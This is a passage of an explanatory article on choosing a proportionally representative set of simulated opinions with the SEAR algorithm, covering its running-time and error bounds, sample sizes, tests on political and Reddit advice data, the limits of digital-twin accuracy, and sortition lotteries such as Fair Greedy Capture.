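Kraiczy and colleagues require the selected responses to satisfy reward PJR+, which is mPJR+ with rewards in place of distances. Suppose there are a thousand people and ten places, and 300 of the people all give an unselected response a reward of at least 0.9. Then at least three of the selected responses must each get at least 0.9 from at least one of those 300.

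Under the factored rewards described earlier, a reward of at least 0.9 is equivalent to a distance of at most 0.447. Reward PJR+ and mPJR+ are then equivalent, and SEAR satisfies both. If the rewards don't factor this way, the provider can run the same algorithm directly on the rewards, lowering a reward threshold instead of growing balls. The result still satisfies reward PJR+ because the budget argument does not depend on the triangle inequality.

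### A faster SEAR

Someone is waiting for the answer, so the selection has to be quick. The first published bound on SEAR's running time was k² · n⁴, which is 10¹⁴ steps for choosing ten people out of a thousand. Kraiczy and colleagues reduce this to about n² · log n, or ten million steps, with some careful bookkeeping:

1. For each candidate, sort all users by distance. This happens only once.
2. For each candidate, record how far down its list the ball must reach to contain one quota of unspent money, and how much money is inside.
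3. Choose the candidate with the smallest such ball. Charge the users in it from the nearest outward, taking everything each one has left until they have paid a full quota.
4. Correct the recorded totals, extend the balls that no longer contain enough money, and repeat.

In each round, every paying user except the last spends their whole remaining budget, which a user can do only once, so there are at most n + k payments in all. Each payment requires one small correction per candidate. The balls never have to shrink, because budgets only fall. All the work after sorting takes about n² steps, so sorting takes most of the time.

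In July 2026, Aziz and colleagues improved the bound for SEAR to the one given earlier, which has an extra term for k. For ten people chosen from a thousand, it is only about twice as large.

### Selecting before simulating

A fast selection saves little time if the model must first query all thousand simulations. The model can avoid this in the ideal case, where each simulation gives the response that its person would like best. Under factored rewards, that response lies exactly at the person's own position, so the model can run SEAR on the positions, query only the ten selected simulations, and get the same ten responses as if it had queried all thousand.

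Two kinds of error arise in practice. First, a simulation may give a response that its person would not have chosen. Let α be the largest angle, over everyone in the pool, between a person's position and their simulation's response. All the vectors have length 1, so the reward is the cosine of the angle. Second, the provider doesn't know people's positions, so it trains a small model to predict the vector for each simulation's response, and these predictions may be wrong. Let η be the largest angle between a predicted response and the actual one.

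Now suppose a group of ℓ quotas is within an angle β of an unselected response. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that at least ℓ of the selected responses are each within

β + 2α + 4η

of some member. The proof adds up the errors along a path. It starts at a member's predicted response and goes to their actual simulated response (η), to their true position (α), to the unselected response (β), and to the prediction for that response (η). The total is β + α + 2η. SEAR works with the predictions, so it selects ℓ simulations whose predictions are at most that far from some member's. Returning from the predictions to that member's true position adds η + α, and going from the selected simulation's prediction to its actual response adds another η.

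Here is what this guarantees a group that is within 20° of an unselected response, which gives each member a reward of at least 0.94:

| Simulation error α | Prediction error η | Angle allowed | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 20° | 0.94 |
| 10° | 0° | 40° | 0.77 |
| 10° | 5° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 15° | 10° | 90° | 0 |
| 20° | 15° | 120° | −0.50 |

In the fourth row, every simulated response has a similarity of at least 0.97 to its person's position, and every prediction has a similarity of at least 0.98 to the simulated response. Both would look excellent in a test, but the group might still get only responses unrelated to what its members want. Since α and η are maxima, one badly simulated person in the pool is enough to make the bound useless. The actual selection can be much better than the bound, which is reached only if all the errors point in the worst direction at once.

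If the provider knows everyone's position, η disappears and the allowed angle falls to α + β + min(α, β). With a simulation error of 15°, the allowed angle is 50° instead of 90°, and the guaranteed reward is 0.64.

### From a sample to the whole population

These guarantees cover only people who have a simulation. To extend them to a population of N people, Kraiczy and colleagues build the pool from a random sample of

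n = ln(2 · k · N / δ) / (2ε²)

people, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. A group now needs an extra share ε of the population to have a claim. With ten places and ε = 0.03, one place requires 13% of the population instead of 10%.

The paper uses the whole world as its example, with N = 8 billion, k = 10, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, and gives a sample size of roughly 9,000. The formula gives 15,997 for these values and 8,999 for ε = 0.04, so the example probably used ε = 0.04.

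The size of the population matters little. A town of 100,000 would still need a sample of about 9,700 for ε = 0.03. The margin ε matters much more:

| People in the pool | Margin ε | Share needed for one of ten places |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 22% |
| 8,999 | 0.04 | 14% |
| 15,997 | 0.03 | 13% |
| about 144,000 | 0.01 | 11% |

A pool of a thousand, the size Kraiczy and colleagues use to illustrate routing, therefore guarantees a place only to groups more than twice as large as the quota.

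The theorem's guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time. A provider would use the same pool for many prompts, and with δ = 0.05 the guarantee could fail for one in twenty. To cover a million prompts at once, the provider could divide δ by a million, which would raise the required sample size from 15,997 to about 23,700.

Sampling also loosens the guaranteed angle from β to 4β. Suppose a group in the population is within β of the response that some person j would give, but j isn't in the sample, so SEAR never considered that response. The proof uses an unselected person a from the sample who is also within β of j. Everyone in the sample who is that close to j is within 2β of a, so SEAR must have selected enough responses within 2β of one of them. Such a response is within 4β of each member of the original group: β from the member to j, β from j to the sampled person, and 2β from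 that person to the response. A group that agrees to within 20° is therefore guaranteed only responses within 80°, or a reward of 0.17. Groups that agree less closely than 45° are guaranteed nothing. This calculation assumes perfect simulations, so simulation errors would weaken the guarantee further.

Another version of the theorem has a factor of 3 in distance, but it covers only claims to responses from people in the sample. The sample size it requires grows with the number of embedding dimensions but doesn't depend on k or the size of the population. For 768 dimensions, a common number, and ε = 0.03, the required sample is about three million people multiplied by an unspecified constant, so the logarithmic formula is more practical. Stratified samples, which contain each region or age group in its true proportion, also work if they are somewhat larger.

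### Tests on political opinions and personal advice

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on two collections of opinions. One comes from Remesh, a platform where people answer contentious questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. In the session they used, 310 people recruited to match the US population discussed the 2024 campus protests. They simulated each participant by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, the person's demographic profile, answers and votes. The session had only four questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 1,000 more on ten related topics.

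The other collection has 992 posts, with responses from 4,567 users, from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Here the simulator was HumanLM, a model trained to match the emotion and stance of users' real responses.

For each k from 3 to 10, the researchers selected simulations in three ways: with SEAR on the predicted responses, with k-means on the same predictions, and at random. They then placed the simulations' actual responses in Blair and colleagues' preference embedding and checked whether each selection satisfied mPJR+. The time for the exact check doubles with each additional place, so for Reddit they used a subsample of 300 users.

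SEAR satisfied mPJR+ on a larger share of prompts than k-means or random choice, for every k and in both collections. The paper charts the rates but doesn't give percentages. All three methods did worse as k grew, though SEAR always passes when it has access to every actual response. The researchers suspect that prediction errors do more damage when smaller groups have claims. With 300 users and ten places, a group of 30 is large enough to have one. The test is also all-or-nothing, so a trivial violation for one group counts as much as the exclusion of a whole side.

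K-means can leave a group without a place even when the group is large enough to meet the quota, and forcing the clusters to be equal in size doesn't fix this. Suppose there are three places to fill, with three people at the center of a triangle and two at each corner. The best division into clusters of three puts one of the central people with each corner pair. The person nearest the middle of each cluster is then at a corner, so nobody from the center gets a place, although the three people there meet the quota.

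Three of the Remesh prompts show what passing or failing can mean for a reader. Each selection had four places:

| Question | SEAR on predictions | k-means | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| May pension fund managers consider ethical or political factors? | four in favor: passes | three in favor, one against: fails | two in favor, two against: fails |
| Should universities allow protest encampments? | two in favor with conditions, two against: passes | four against: fails | one in favor, three against: passes |
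| Should high school students be encouraged to take part in activism and civil disobedience? | three in favor, one in favor of activism only: fails | two in favor, two against: fails | three in favor, one against: passes |

On encampments, mPJR+ catches a serious omission, since k-means left out everyone who would allow them. On pension funds, it is harder to agree with the verdict. About 80% of the simulated participants were in favor, so three to one is close to the true split. The k-means selection failed because the opponents fell short of the 25% quota and the people in favor had a claim to more answers very close to their own. SEAR therefore chose four answers that say nearly the same thing. A reader who wants to know what people think would learn more from the k-means selection. The provider could use a larger k to give smaller groups a claim, but prediction errors then matter more.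 (The researchers chose these prompts from those that were easiest to draw in two dimensions, so they may not be typical.)

### When simulations misrepresent people

These tests measure how well a few simulations represent the other simulations. Kraiczy and colleagues had no access to the participants' real preferences on the new prompts, so they treated each simulated response as if it were the person's own view, which sets α to zero.

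Data from Reddit give direct evidence of a large error in the simulations. Most users on the forum tell posters that they were not in the wrong. When a real user had told a poster the opposite, HumanLM's simulation of that user still sided with the poster 87% of the time, counting only responses with a clear verdict. Suppose 30% of real users think a poster was in the wrong, and the simulations reverse 87% of those verdicts and none of the others. Only 3.9% of the simulations then disagree with the poster. With five places, the quota is 20%, which the real critics easily meet. The simulated critics wouldn't meet the quota until there were 26 places. With fewer places, SEAR could leave them out, and the selection would still pass the mPJR+ check.

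Researchers call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the real people, across a large set of comparisons. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no personal information.

The paper also cites a more encouraging result, in which twins built from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people reached 85% relative accuracy on a general social survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their earlier answers. If people repeat their earlier answers 80% of the time, a relative accuracy of 85% means the twin matches 68% of their answers.

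High accuracy and low correlation can go together. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes is right 80% of the time but doesn't identify who would answer no. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds this problem in personality questionnaires. Many of the models it tests give scores close to the human average, even where their average error is low. GPT-4 is the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

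More information about each person may help. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) recommends building twins from survey panels, which collect hundreds of answers per person over many years. It still calls every twin a "lossy representation", whose answers a similar person could have given.

For choosing a panel of opinions, that loss isn't always harmful. Suppose Ana's simulation gives Ben's opinion and Ben's gives Ana's. Both are wrong, and α may be large, but the pool still contains the same opinions in the same numbers, so SEAR can make an equally good selection. Errors that pull everyone toward the average, like the Reddit error, are much worse because they shrink or erase the minority groups that proportionality should protect. A provider should therefore check whether each opinion is as common among the simulations as among the people, separately for different parts of the population. Kraiczy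 and colleagues leave open how to choose simulations when some subgroups are harder to simulate than others.

Researchers could run a first test on the Remesh data by hiding each participant's answer to one of the four original questions, simulating it from the other three answers, and comparing the simulated answer with the real one. They could then use the participants' votes on one another's statements to check whether a quota of real people preferred a statement that the selection left out.

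Even an accurate simulation can mislead readers about whom it speaks for. One of the responses that k-means selected on pension funds began "As a Christian and a conservative". K-means chose it for its position among the opinions on that one question, but readers may take it as the view of Christians or conservatives in general. Using mPJR+ wouldn't make the response represent either group, since mPJR+ requires only that a selected response be close enough to one member of a group.

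### Selecting real people by lot

An organizer can avoid simulation errors by consulting real people chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. More than 40 organizations in over 25 countries run citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected panel discusses an issue and makes recommendations. In *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, Ebadian and Micha (2024) ask whether a lottery can give everyone the same chance of selection and still produce only panels that are close to the core.

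The simplest lottery, in which every panel is equally likely, can produce very unrepresentative panels. If the twelve users in the running example choose three people from among themselves this way, 25% of the possible panels include none of the four people at 100, and 49% leave out the group at 100, the group at 104, or both. The people left out could cut their distance to zero by having a panel member from their own group, so such a panel is not proportionally fair for any finite α.

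Organizers usually prevent this with quotas for characteristics such as sex, age and education. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so it soon exceeds the number of seats. The core doesn't require organizers to list the groups.

Ebadian and Micha's algorithm, Fair Greedy Capture, treats the chance of selection like a budget in SEAR:

1. Everyone starts with a chance of k/n, and balls grow around all of them.
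2. When the unused chances in a ball add up to 1, the ball earns one seat and uses up exactly that amount. It then stops growing.
3. After k balls have earned seats, nobody has any chance left. The algorithm draws one person for each ball, in proportion to the chances they contributed.

Someone may have contributed to several balls but must not take two seats. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff guarantees a lottery over complete panels that avoids this and keeps everyone's overall chance at k/n. In the running example, each person starts with a chance of 1/4. The four people at 100 share one seat, the four at 104 share another, and the scattered four share the third, so every panel has one member from each group.

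The lottery guarantees a weaker factor than Greedy Capture because it may pick someone up to 2r from others in the ball, whereas Greedy Capture picks the ball's center, which is at most r from anyone in it. With this change, the earlier proof bounds one user's improvement by z and another's by 3 + 2/z. The bounds are equal at z = (3 + √17)/2, or about 3.56, and some instances reach this factor. If people care about their q-th nearest panel member instead, the same algorithm guarantees a factor of 6 for every q at once.

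No lottery with equal chances can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose one person is at a hub, everyone else is 1 away from the hub, and any two of the others are 2 apart. In a large population, such a lottery rarely puts the person at the hub on the panel. When it doesn't, everyone else without a seat is 2 away from the nearest member and would be only 1 away from the person at the hub. Cookson and colleagues proved that a factor of 2 is always possible without the requirement of equal chances, if the candidates include every user's position. Whether a lottery with equal chances can do better than 3.56 is unknown.

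The plain lottery does better when judged on average over its draws than when each panel is judged separately. For any rival panel of size s, the average number of people who would be better off with it by a factor of more than 4 is less than s quotas. This does little to help a group that has no representative on the panel actually drawn.

Ebadian and Micha compared the two lotteries for panels of 40, where any profile shared by at least 2.5% of people is entitled to a seat. On US census records with five characteristics, many people had identical profiles, and in 84% of trials the plain lottery left out a group that was entitled to a seat. Fair Greedy Capture's violation factor stayed below 1.6. On a British survey with about 250 characteristics, no profile covered more than 0.2% of people, and the plain lottery had no such failures. Fair Greedy Capture's violation factor stayed below 1.25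 on that survey.

The core doesn't guarantee balance on any one characteristic. Ebadian and Micha point out that an all-male panel could be in the core of a population that is half women, if the distances depend mostly on other characteristics. An organizer can require one member from each ball and add quotas for sex or age, as far as the two requirements are compatible. The same approach works when the panel must be drawn from volunteers, if the organizer knows the characteristics of the whole population and can build the balls from them.

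A SAGE system could also use Fair Greedy Capture's lottery to choose its simulations. With fixed tie-breaking, SEAR uses the same ten simulations every time a user asks the same question, and some people's simulations may never be chosen. The lottery would give each simulation an equal chance. A large group of like-minded people could still get several places, because Fair Greedy Capture's balls stop growing once they are opened. However, users who repeat a question would get different simulations each time, and might mistake the change of panel for a change of opinion.
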